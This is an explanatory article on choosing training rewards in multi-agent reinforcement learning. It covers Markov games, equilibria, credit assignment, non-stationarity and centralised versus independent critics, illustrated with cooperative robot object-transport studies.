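# Choosing rewards for coordinated behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

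## How several agents learn from rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards in a shared environment. An agent here is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a robot, a traffic light, a bidding program or a video game character. The designer writes a rule that assigns rewards, rather than specifying the behaviour in advance, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that collects more of them. When there are several agents, the designer has to decide which of them to reward as well as what to reward.

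In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport*, Pandit, Shrestha and Fern (2025) trained four-legged robots to carry a box together. Each robot has a single arm that ends in a flat pad, so it cannot grip. Two robots have to press on the box from different sides, lift it and walk with it, without exchanging messages. A planner gives each robot a contact point on the box, a common start signal and commands for speed and height, but the robots have to learn to press, balance and keep in step.

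The designer has to choose the numerical reward each robot receives as it learns, and different choices can produce quite different teams. Both robots could receive the same reward whenever the box moves as commanded. Or each robot could receive its own reward for pressing squarely on its own side, with a penalty for straying from its place.

### One agent

With a single robot, the environment is in some *state* at each time step. The state is everything that affects what happens next, such as positions, speeds and the weight of the box. The robot takes an *action*, such as a set of target angles for its joints. The environment then moves to a new state, and the learning algorithm receives a *reward*, a single number that scores that step. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance.

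Training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, rather than at the next reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. Raising γ from near 0 to near 1 increases the weight of distant rewards from almost nothing to almost full.

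A *value function* predicts return. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. The state-value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy can choose well by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

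Q-learning is a method for estimating those values from experience, and according to Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2008), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, most MARL algorithms up to that time derived from it. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the algorithm makes this change:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

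The agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action b available next, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum, y. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best next action has value 6, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The sum is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate rises from 4 to 5.2.

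According to Buşoniu and colleagues, these corrections converge on the optimal values when repeated often enough, provided the algorithm stores a separate value for every pair of state and action, shrinks the learning rate on a suitable schedule, and never stops trying every action in every state. The proof also assumes that the environment follows fixed rules, and other learning agents break that assumption.

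A walking robot has far too many states for a table, so current systems use neural networks. Many of them are *actor-critic* methods, which train two functions. The actor is the policy, and the *critic* predicts return. To judge an action, the algorithm compares r + γV(s′), the reward plus the critic's discounted prediction for the new state, with V(s), the critic's earlier prediction. It then makes the action more likely in that state if the step turned out better than predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse.

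All of this happens during training. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separates the agent from the algorithm because the algorithm uses rewards to compare policies, while a policy never takes a reward as input and can run where there are none. The designer can therefore base a reward on facts that no agent will ever sense, as long as someone can measure them during training. Pandit and colleagues, for example, could reward accurate movement of the box in the simulator even though the robots could not measure its speed directly.

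### Several agents

With more than one agent, the next state depends on the *joint action*, the combination of actions that all agents take at one step. The standard model is the *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function and one reward function per agent. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and joint action. The reward functions also depend on the joint action, so a robot that takes the same action twice can earn 5 the first time and nothing the second because its partner acted differently.

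In the basic Markov game, every agent observes the full state. For teams whose agents can't, such as robots with a large box between them, researchers use the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Amato describes two differences from the general Markov game. Each agent receives only its own observation, drawn with a probability that depends on the joint action and the new state, and the whole team receives the same reward from a single function R(s, **a**), where **a** is the joint action. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on its own history of actions and observations, the state changes, the team receives its reward, and each agent receives its own new observation. A solution is a set of policies, one per agent, that together give the highest expected return. Finding the best set exactly is feasible only for small problems.

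Each box carrier has its own observations, as in a Dec-POMDP, but part of its reward is also its own, so neither definition fits neatly. A partially observable stochastic game allows both individual observations and individual rewards. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all agents receive the same reward.

Buşoniu and colleagues classify tasks by how the agents' reward functions relate. A task is fully cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, and fully competitive if there are two agents and one's reward is always the negative of the other's. All other tasks are mixed. The same physical job can therefore fall into different classes depending on its rewards. If two robots receive the same reward for moving a box, the task is cooperative. If the designer also penalizes each robot for its own battery use, perhaps for sound engineering reasons, the task becomes mixed,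 because each robot now gets more reward if the other does the heavy work.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

For a single agent, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. With several agents, this definition is incomplete because each agent's return also depends on what the others do. In game theory, a *best response* is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected return while the other agents' policies stay fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

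Suppose two robots are gripping a box, and each must either lift or hold still. If both lift, the box rises and each earns 10. If only one lifts, the box tips and each earns 0. If both hold still, the box stays on the floor and each earns 2.

| Reward to each robot | Robot 2 lifts | Robot 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 lifts** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 holds** | 0 | 2 |

Each robot's best response is to match its partner, since lifting together earns 10, holding together earns 2, and mismatched actions earn 0. Both lifting and both holding are therefore Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each robot lifts with probability 1/6. Either action then earns 10/6 on average, so neither robot can do better by switching. Every one-shot game of this kind with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium if policies may use chance.

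An equilibrium is only guaranteed to be stable against changes by one agent at a time. Two robots that have learned to hold still are stuck with a reward of 2 when they could get 10 by lifting together. They have the same interests, but a robot that starts lifting alone tips the box.

### Who may use what information during training

The designer also chooses what information the learning algorithm and the finished policies may use. There are three common arrangements.

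A *central controller* receives every agent's observations and selects the joint action. The team then acts as a single learner, so ordinary Q-learning applies, with joint actions in place of individual ones. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with six possible actions each have 216 joint actions, and ten such robots have about 60 million. The robots also need a fast and reliable link to the controller while they work.

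Under *independent learning*, each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This approach is simple, and it is the only option when agents must learn during deployment with no shared training phase. However, the other agents keep changing their policies, so each agent's environment changes while it is learning.

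*Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) uses shared information during training to produce policies that need only local observations afterwards. Amato describes it as the most common arrangement. The shared information often goes into the critic, because a critic given every agent's observations can predict return better than one given only some of them. The critic is used only during training, so the finished agents can act without it.

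Pandit and colleagues tried all three on their robots. Their main system uses CTDE, in which all robots share one policy that works from local information, while each robot's critic also receives every teammate's local inputs. When they trained with independent critics instead, learning was unstable and the robots never managed a synchronised lift or steady transport. They attribute this to the agents adapting simultaneously, but give no figures for these runs. They could test central control only with two robots. When carrying a 2 kg log, the centrally controlled pair dropped it in 6.7% of trials, and the comparable decentralised pair in 0.3%. This is limited evidence, from one object and one team size, that a controller with more information does not necessarily do better. They suspect that the larger space of joint actions made central control harder to learn.

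### Team score, training reward and behaviour

The reward used in training is different from the designer's goal, so we use separate names for three things. The *team score*, written G, is the measure of joint performance that the designer wants to be high. The *training reward* is the number the algorithm receives for each agent at each step. The *behaviour* is what the agents do once they have learned.

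Pandit and colleagues scored the box carriers on five separate measures: errors in forward speed, turning speed and height; the share of trials in which the robots dropped or failed to lift the load; and the share in which a robot fell or collided. A designer who wants a single G has to decide how many dropped boxes count as much as one fallen robot, because no learning algorithm can make that decision.

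The training reward is quite different. It combines eleven groups of terms, which switch on and off as training moves from pressing to lifting to walking. The main one, the "constellation" reward, compares points fixed to a robot's body and pad with the places those points would occupy if the robot were bolted to the box. The reward falls as the average squared distance between the two sets grows. It gives the algorithm something to improve at every step, long before a pair of robots has carried anything, though lining up the points is not a goal in itself.

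In *TeamHOI* (2026), human-like figures carry a table together, and every agent receives the same transport reward, exp(−0.15 d²), where d is the table's distance from its target. The reward is 1 at the target and 0.55 at a distance of 2, but it is zero for all agents unless every agent has both hands on the table. *Shape Formation for the Cooperative Transportation of Arbitrary Objects* (2026) combines individual and collective rewards. Each robot is rewarded for moving towards the object's footprint and staying inside it, penalised for collisions, and rewarded more when the robots share the load well. A fixed bonus is added only when the whole team is in place and the load-sharing measure passes a threshold.

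Pandit and colleagues showed how much the choice of reward matters by training policies with and without the constellation reward and scoring them all on the same five measures. At every team size from two to ten, the policies trained with it tracked the commands more closely and dropped fewer boxes. In teams of five, robots trained with the constellation reward tracked speed about 50% better than robots trained without it, even though they were told the position of their contact point only at the start and the others received it throughout.

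Agents can also behave in ways that no reward term specifies. In one case, a policy trained only with pairs of robots controlled three robots carrying a box, one on one side and two on the other. The two together pushed about as hard as the one opposite. No term directly rewarded dividing force evenly between robots, although penalties for tilting and jerking the box favoured it indirectly.

A small change to the lifting game shows the distinction in the other direction. Suppose G is 1 if the box leaves the floor and 0 otherwise, and the designer tries to save power by subtracting 11 from a robot's reward whenever it lifts. Two robots that both lift now earn −1 each. Holding still is now each robot's best response to anything its partner does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to hold still, which gives a G of 0, and a better learning algorithm would only reach that equilibrium sooner.

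## Identifying the difficulty: what the surveys list

When two robots leave a box on the floor, the cause may be their rewards, as it was when each lift carried a penalty of 11. But the rewards may be sound, and the robots may have failed to learn from them. A designer who rewrites the rewards in that case changes the one part that worked. Surveys of MARL list what else can go wrong, but they disagree about which difficulty is central, and the older ones hardly treat the reward as something to design.

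### What should the agents learn?

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Panait and Luke, 2005) covers only cooperative teams. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), Panait and Luke divided the field into team learning, in which a single learner works out what every agent should do, and concurrent learning, in which several learners work at once.

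Buşoniu and colleagues also covered competitive and mixed tasks, where it is hard to say what the agents should learn. The agents' returns are correlated, so an algorithm cannot maximise each one separately. In one of their examples, two cleaning robots reach a junction between two wings of a building. Both prefer the left wing because it is smaller. If they split up, the robot on the left earns 3 and the robot on the right earns 2. If they choose the same wing, both earn 0. Only one robot can earn 3, so no policy maximises both returns. A designer could maximise the sum instead, but both splits give 5, so the sum does not determine which robot should go left. Using the sum also adds a judgement that neither reward function contains.

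Researchers responded by setting goals for the learning process. Buşoniu and colleagues group these under *stability*, meaning that an agent's policy eventually stops changing, and *adaptation*, meaning that an agent maintains or improves its performance while the others change. Bowling and Veloso required one property of each kind. An agent had to converge on a fixed policy when the others used algorithms from a specified class, and find a best response when the others kept their policies fixed. If every agent has both properties, the group ends in a Nash equilibrium. A different goal, called no-regret, requires an agent to earn at least as much as any fixed policy would have earned, whatever the others do. Powers and Shoham required minimum average rewards instead of convergence, with separate minimums for play against a chosen class of opponents, copies of the learner, and all other opponents.

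Stability and adaptation conflict. An agent whose behaviour settles is easier to analyse and gives its partners something fixed to adapt to. However, its partners are unpredictable, and an agent that settles too firmly may keep responding to behaviour they have since dropped. Buşoniu and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can be both perfectly stable and perfectly adaptive. They ask for guaranteed bounds on each property, and on how badly agents may perform while they are still learning. They also acknowledge that researchers had mostly defined these goals for games with a single state, and that nobody had made clear how meeting them in each state relates to performance in a longer task.

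A bigger gap for someone choosing rewards is that all these goals measure a learner against the rewards it already has. The two robots stuck holding still would pass on both counts, since their policies have stopped changing and each is a best response to the other. Buşoniu and colleagues mention reward design only in their closing outlook, where they list it with human teaching and preprogrammed reflexes as a way to supply knowledge of the task. They do not include credit assignment among their challenges, although Wong and colleagues trace the problem to work by Minsky in 1961.

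### Partners that keep changing

Matignon and colleagues (2012) returned to cooperative games to evaluate independent learners. By 2017, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues treated non-stationarity as the key challenge of the field. They sorted algorithms by how they respond to it, in increasing order of sophistication. An algorithm can ignore the change, forget outdated experience, prepare for particular kinds of partner, learn a model of each partner, or allow for partners that are modelling it in return.

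Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2018), in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed the first wave of work with deep neural networks and gave a longer list of "pathologies". They named non-stationarity, the growth in joint states and actions, credit assignment, joint exploration and relative overgeneralisation, in which agents come to prefer an action that does tolerably with many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action. They also observed that researchers were now working on larger problems and paying much less attention to convergence guarantees, which had been the core of the stability goal.

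Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, again put changing partners first. They illustrate the problem with repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one agent favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, the first then adapts to that, and this may never end. Credit assignment, partial observability and differences between agents come second. They also point out that nobody had tested any of the techniques they reviewed in environments where the number of agents changes.

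### Which rewards produce coordination?

Wong and colleagues name four challenges: computational complexity, non-stationarity, partial observability and credit assignment. They sort the methods into five groups. Centralised training with decentralised execution, opponent modelling and communication give agents information they would otherwise lack, in training or in use. The other two groups, efficient coordination and reward shaping, work largely through the rewards.

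The surveys use the term "credit assignment" for two different problems. The first is working out how much an agent contributed to a shared reward when others were acting at the same time. The second is designing a reward function that promotes collaboration, which the surveys describe as especially hard when the agents' interests partly conflict. They also warn that agents can become lazy. Once one agent has a good policy, another may hold back to avoid disturbing it.

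It would be clearer to separate estimating contributions to an existing reward, which an algorithm can do, from deciding what the reward should be, which the designer has to do. Knowing exactly who contributed what would not help two robots that each incur a penalty of 11 for lifting.

In discussing efficient coordination, Wong and colleagues ask how to design rewards that lead agents to adjust to one another and keep out of each other's way. Buşoniu and colleagues had instead taken the rewards as fixed and asked what a learner should achieve with them. Wong and colleagues have no general answer. Some of the studies they review improved coordination by penalising unequal outcomes or by making agents value their teammates' rewards. But these added reward terms are hard to balance against the task's own reward, and whether they produce cooperation may depend on the task.

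In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) make the reward one of eight modules that an experimenter should be able to swap independently. They complain that published experiments often describe the reward vaguely. One paper they cite mentions a "cooperative reward" without making clear whether the agents' rewards are fully shared. A reader then cannot tell how much of a result came from the algorithm and how much from the reward.

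Maisonhaute and colleagues also describe how the type of reward affects the other difficulties. A single shared reward removes conflicts of interest but makes credit assignment harder, and more so as the team grows. Directly opposed rewards worsen non-stationarity, because each agent's best action then depends heavily on what its opponent does. Both problems become milder as an agent's reward depends less on the other agents. These arguments rest mainly on definitions rather than measurements. They cite three earlier works on shared rewards, including Gronauer and Diepold's survey *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer.

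Making rewards more independent can discourage agents from cooperating, as a foraging example shows. Two agents collect resources and lose some reward at every time step until they have collected everything. If they share all rewards, they do best to divide the resources and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for what it collects itself, an agent may gain by first taking the resources nearest the other agent, even though collecting everything then takes longer.

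| Survey | Difficulties it names, the main one first | How it sorts the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Buşoniu and colleagues, 2008 | Specifying the learning goal; non-stationarity, coordination, exploration, growth in joint states and actions | By type of task and by how far agents take account of each other |
| Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2017 | Non-stationarity, made worse by abrupt changes and limited observation | Ignore, forget, prepare for target partners, learn models, theory of mind |
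| Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2018 | No single main one: non-stationarity, growth in joint states and actions, credit assignment, joint exploration, relative overgeneralisation | Emergent behaviour, communication, cooperation, modelling other agents |
| Papoudakis and colleagues, 2019 | Non-stationarity; credit assignment, partial observability, differences between agents | Centralised critics, decentralised learning, opponent modelling, learning to adapt quickly, communication |
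| Wong and colleagues, 2022 | No single main one: computational complexity, non-stationarity, partial observability, credit assignment | Centralised training, opponent modelling, communication, efficient coordination, reward shaping |
| Maisonhaute and colleagues, 2026 | No single main one: non-stationarity, partial knowledge, credit assignment, scalability | Eight modules, one of them reward modelling |

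Only the two most recent surveys in the table give reward a separate heading. The older ones predate much of the work behind that change. In 2008 most algorithms still stored values in tables and ran on single-state games or small grids. Studies of social dilemmas that unfold over many steps, which Wong and colleagues draw on heavily, date mostly from 2017 onwards. Their survey already looks dated in one respect. They complain that many studies need handcrafted rewards for each environment, but some researchers now want language models to design those rewards.

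### Where the lists overlap

The surveys use "coordination" to mean different things. Buşoniu and colleagues mean mainly that agents must break ties in the same way. In their example, two robots moving in formation approach an obstacle. Passing it together is worth 10, whether they go left or right. Even if both robots have learned these values correctly, robot 1 may go right because it expects robot 2 to go right, while robot 2 goes left because it expects robot 1 to go left. They then collide, which has a value of −10. Wong and colleagues use "efficient coordination" mostly for social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly. A rule such as "always pass on the left" settles the robots' tie because neither gains by breaking it, whereas an agent in a social dilemma does gain by breaking the rule.

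There is also some confusion about what causes the credit assignment problem. Wong and colleagues attribute it to agents acting at the same time in one passage and to partial observability in another. Simultaneous action is the better explanation. Even an agent that sees everything receives only a single reward for the whole team, and it cannot tell from that reward what the team would have earned if it had acted differently.

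Credit assignment and non-stationarity are also easy to confuse, because both arise from an agent's results depending on the others. But non-stationarity requires the partners' policies to change, whereas credit assignment can be hard even when those policies are fixed. Suppose each of ten agents has a fixed policy of adding 0 or 1 to the team reward with equal probability. One agent's choice changes the total by 1, while the other nine make it vary with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a hundred such agents, that standard deviation is about 5, and an agent needs roughly eleven times as many trials to detect its own effect equally well.

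Scale is the least distinct item on the lists. Maisonhaute and colleagues count it as a separate challenge but also say that adding agents worsens the other three.

### From lists to tests

A designer can tell many of these difficulties apart in a simulator by freezing agents, restoring saved states and giving policies extra information. The tests below follow from the definitions of the difficulties rather than from an established protocol.

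| Difficulty | Symptom in training | Test, and the result that points to this difficulty | Can a change of reward cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at odds with the team score | Returns rise while G stays flat or falls | Start the agents in behaviour known to be good and continue training: they abandon it | Yes |
| Settling on a poor joint action | G levels off at a low value | Same test: they keep to the good behaviour | Sometimes |
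| Non-stationarity | Returns swing up and down without settling | Freeze the partners' policies and train one agent: its return now climbs steadily | Partly |
| Credit assignment | Learning slows as the team grows, or some agents stay idle | Restore a saved state and change one agent's action: G changes, but by much less than it usually varies | Often |
| Joint exploration | Returns stay near their starting level | Count successes in the training data: there are almost none | Often |
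| Partial observability | An agent acts alike in situations that call for different actions | Give the policies the full state and retrain: G rises clearly | Rarely |
| Scale | Small teams learn and large ones do not | Train the large team for longer: G is still climbing | Partly |

The test with known good behaviour comes first because it shows whether the reward is worth keeping. In the original lifting game, two robots that start by lifting together will continue, since a robot that stops receives 0 instead of 10. The reward supports the right behaviour, and the difficulty is reaching it. If each lift carries a penalty of 11, both robots soon stop lifting. The designer should train the critic on the good behaviour before letting the policies change, because an untrained critic can drive agents away from good behaviour under any reward. In a game this small, the designer can instead calculate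 what each robot would gain by deviating.

When agents have settled on a poor joint action, a new reward can make the better one more attractive or less risky. It can also break ties. If passing the obstacle on the left were worth 11 and passing on the right still 10, there would be only one best joint action, and two robots that knew the values would both choose it.

Freezing the partners works as a test because, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note in their 2017 survey, single-agent algorithms suffice when the other agents are not learning. The frozen partners should keep choosing actions with the same randomness as before. Otherwise the test also removes the noise that makes credit assignment hard, and an improvement could come from either change. The return can also rise without the team succeeding. For example, a robot paired with a frozen partner that always holds still quickly learns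 to hold still as well.

Changing the reward can only partly reduce non-stationarity. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that even if an agent's reward did not depend on the other agents, their actions would still affect the next state. A box carrier rewarded only for its own pressing would still feel the box move differently whenever its partner's policy changed. Changing the reward helps more with credit assignment, because the designer can give each agent a signal closer to its own contribution, for example by using difference rewards.

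Joint exploration fails because agents exploring independently rarely try the required actions at the same moment. If four robots must lift a box together and each tries independently on 5% of steps, all four will try at once in about one step in 160,000. Until that happens, a reward for lifting the box gives them nothing to learn from. Rewards for partial progress can help, but they may also introduce the conflict with the team score that the first test is meant to detect.

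Rewards help least with partial observability. As Maisonhaute and colleagues explain, an agent that cannot distinguish two states may act identically in both, even if it knows the best action for each. A reward could encourage the agent to look around or send messages, but only if it can do so. In the full-state test, a clear improvement shows that the agents lacked information, but no improvement may only mean that the larger input was harder to learn from.

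Wong and colleagues stress that these difficulties usually occur together, so finding one does not rule out the others. When training with independent critics became unstable, Pandit and colleagues attributed the instability to the robots all adapting at once. But those critics had also lost information about the state of the team, which could have caused the same instability. Training one robot while its teammates' policies stayed fixed, with its critic still limited to its own inputs, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

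## Choosing a training method when every partner is also learning

The transition probabilities show why a robot's problem keeps changing while its partner is learning, even though the box, the floor and the rewards stay the same. Suppose agent i takes action $a_i$ in state s while the other agents take the actions $a_{-i}$, and the Markov game gives a probability $P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ of reaching state s′. Agent i does not choose $a_{-i}$, so it experiences an average over its partners' policies $\pi_j$:

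$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

For each combination of partner actions, the formula multiplies the probability that the partners choose it by the probability that s′ follows, and adds up the results. Agent i's expected reward is the same kind of average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that if the partners' policies are fixed, agent i has an ordinary single-agent problem, and the best policy for that problem is its best response. But because the sum includes the partners' policies, $P_i$ changes when a partner updates its policy, unless the partner's action doesn't affect what happens next.

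In the lifting game, let p be the probability that the partner lifts. A robot that lifts raises the box with probability p and earns 10p on average, while a robot that holds still earns 2(1 − p), so lifting is better when p is above 1/6. At p = 0.1, lifting earns 1 and holding earns 1.8, so the robot should hold. If the partner's next updates raise p to 0.3, lifting earns 3 and holding earns 1.4, so the robot should lift.

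### Why old estimates and old data mislead

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that each new sample is a noisy measurement of a fixed quantity. When partners learn, that quantity changes, so the proof no longer guarantees that the estimates approach the optimal values or that the action with the highest estimate is a best response. The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink over time. An agent that shrinks its rate may stop responding while its partners are still changing, but with a constant rate its estimates keep fluctuating even after its partners have settled.

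Agents can also keep switching actions indefinitely. Suppose the two cleaning robots at the junction both go left and earn nothing. Each learns that going right would have earned 2, so both switch, and then each learns that going left would have earned 3, so both switch back. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) notes that agents may never settle if each jumps to its highest-valued action, and recommends less aggressive updates. If the cleaning robots instead change their probabilities of going left or right in small steps, any initial difference between them grows until one goes left and the other goes right.

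Stored experience causes a related problem. Many single-agent algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. This works because a record that action a led from state s to state s′ stays valid however much the agent's policy changes. With several agents, the record also reflects what the partners were doing at the time. Suppose a robot's buffer holds 900 rounds from when its partner lifted with probability 0.1 and 100 rounds from after the change to 0.3, and the robot lifted and held equally often in each set. Averaged over the buffer, lifting seems to earn 1.2 and holding 1.76, so the robot keeps holding, although lifting now earns more than twice as much.

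Foerster and colleagues (2017) corrected for this by reweighting old experience. Papoudakis and colleagues report that this significantly improved independent Q-learning on a task in the video game StarCraft. In the lifting game, an old round in which the partner lifted would count 0.3/0.1 = 3 times, and one in which it held still would count 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78 times. Calculating these weights requires the partner's action probabilities both at the time of the old round and now. The weights also multiply across partners, so in a large team a few records can dominate the estimate.

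### What the remedies need

A *centralised critic* needs the observations, and often the actions, of all agents during training. In MADDPG, a method by Lowe and colleagues (2017), each agent has its own critic with access to everyone's observations and actions. Once all the actions are inputs, the probabilities of the next state are fixed, but the return that the critic predicts still depends on what the partners do later. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that each agent then perceives the environment as stationary. Garrido-Merchán points out that such a critic has a stable target only while the joint policy stays the same. In the one-step lifting game, lifting together is always worth 10, so a critic can learn that value once. But during a long carry, the value of lifting now depends on whether the partner will still be holding up its end ten steps later.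 The robot also still has to act without seeing its partner's choice, so its best action still changes at p = 1/6.

Agents can also *update more slowly*. In the algorithm from *Gradient play in stochastic games*, all agents keep their policies fixed while they collect data, then each makes one small policy update before collecting more. Each agent needs to observe only the state and its own actions and rewards, though the agents must agree on when to update. This takes a lot of data. Two agents learning to meet on a nine-cell grid took 300 updates with 10,000 moves before each, or three million moves in total. Selective rules, such as raising estimates faster than lowering them, mainly affect which joint action the agents settle on.

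*Modelling other agents* means predicting what partners will do and using the prediction to choose an action. Raileanu and colleagues (2018) had an agent reuse its own policy network, which takes the agent's goal and its partner's goal as inputs. The agent swaps the two goals to predict what it would do in its partner's place, and adjusts its guess about the partner's goal until the predictions match the partner's actual moves. He and colleagues (2016) used a separate network to encode the other agent's behaviour. Both approaches need observations of the partner. Their predictions can become outdated when the partner changes, and may be wrong for partners unlike those the agent trained with. Some methods also predict the partner's next learning step, which lets an agent influence what its partner learns.

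*Meta-learning* prepares an agent to adapt to later changes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018) extended a method that searches for initial network parameters from which an agent can adapt in a few updates. Training therefore has to include changes like those the agent will meet later. The agent still needs rewards to learn from after deployment, and several agents that all adapt quickly can still keep disrupting each other's learning.

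In *self-play*, an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. This requires only the agent's own observations and a designer who controls all the copies. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, played only against its current version. Papoudakis and colleagues note that this can produce the same moves game after game, but that the randomness of backgammon prevented it. Later systems for Go and simulated locomotion drew opponents at random from current and earlier versions, which exposed the learner to a wider range of play. Self-play does not guarantee that the policies settle, though, and it can be impossible to tell from the returns that they haven't. In a zero-sum example from Garrido-Merchán, a measure of the policies' distance from equilibrium grew from 0.036 to 1.202 over 2,000 steps while the return stayed at zero. Copies may also develop habits that work only with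 each other.

### Independent learners and centralised critics compared

Tan (1993) simulated hunters chasing prey on a grid. Some learned alone with Q-learning, while others shared what they sensed, their past episodes or their policies. Sharing episodes or policies sped up learning but required communication. When hunters had to catch prey jointly, those that learned as partners eventually did much better than those that learned alone, although they could learn more slowly at first.

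Modern comparisons often use two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much a policy gains from a large change in one update. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives the objective for the independent version, IPPO, in which agent i maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\big]$$

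Here $\rho_i$ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The advantage $A_i$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had probability 0.5, raising it above 0.6 does not increase the objective any further in that update. PPO also trains on fresh data instead of a large replay buffer. Researchers designed both features for single agents, but clipping also slows the changes that partners see, and training on fresh data avoids much of the stale experience.

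In IPPO, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations. MAPPO, the multi-agent version, keeps the same objective but calculates the advantage with a critic that receives information from all agents. The "independent" in IPPO can be misleading, because *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also describes a variant in which all agents share network parameters. Those agents act separately but learn from pooled experience.

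De Witt and colleagues introduced IPPO in 2020 and found that it matched or beat leading centralised methods on a set of StarCraft battles. In 2021, Yu and colleagues obtained strong results with MAPPO in StarCraft, simulated football, the card game Hanabi and simple movement tasks. A 2021 benchmark released with the EPyMARL software compared nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks. Independent learners did adequately overall but fell behind centralised training in environments where each agent saw little of the state.

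Newer results are just as mixed. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources between service centres, MAPPO's average return after 30,000 episodes was −5.68 and IPPO's was −17.81. The gap in actual service was smaller. At the final checkpoint, MAPPO provided 11.4% more service across the network than IPPO, though its worst-served centre did 31.0% better. In three scenarios of *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, IPPO beat MAPPO, possibly because centralised critics sometimes generalise poorly or give misleading value estimates.

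Returns can even conflict with the task measure. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025), MAPPO's final reward was 1.92 and IPPO's was −23.19, which the paper presents as evidence for centralised training. But the reported landmark coverage was 0.273 for MAPPO and 0.960 for IPPO. If coverage is the share of landmarks the agents reached, as the name suggests, the independent learners performed the task far better. The comparison can't support a general claim about coordination until someone explains this discrepancy.

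*Coordination Matters* (2026) compared nine methods and found that no way of training was best on every measure. MAPPO and a related method with a centralised critic often had among the highest returns, but did not always have the fewest conflicts or the least forced idling. Memory use is another consideration. According to *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), which trains agents in a model of the European carbon market, IPPO's total memory grows only linearly with the number of agents and each network stays the same size, but IPPO offers no protection against credit assignment problems.

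A centralised critic is a reasonable first choice when the designer has a simulator and agents see little of the state. It is still worth training independent learners on the same rewards, tuning both methods with equal effort, and comparing them on the team score G.

### When independent learners provably settle

Garrido-Merchán cites a 2003 proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that no deterministic learning rule without memory can lead agents to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent uses only its own payoffs and the behaviour it sees. Rules with some memory and randomness can do better, but most convergence guarantees hold only for games with a special structure.

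*Markov potential games* have such a structure. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define them by the existence of one function Φ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's incentives. If agent i switches from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep theirs, then from every starting state

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

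where $V_i$ is agent i's expected return. An agent that moves its policy in the direction that most increases its own return is therefore also moving in the direction that increases Φ. When all agents do this in small enough steps, they climb the same function together, even though none of them knows what it is. They stop where no agent can raise Φ alone, which is a Nash equilibrium.

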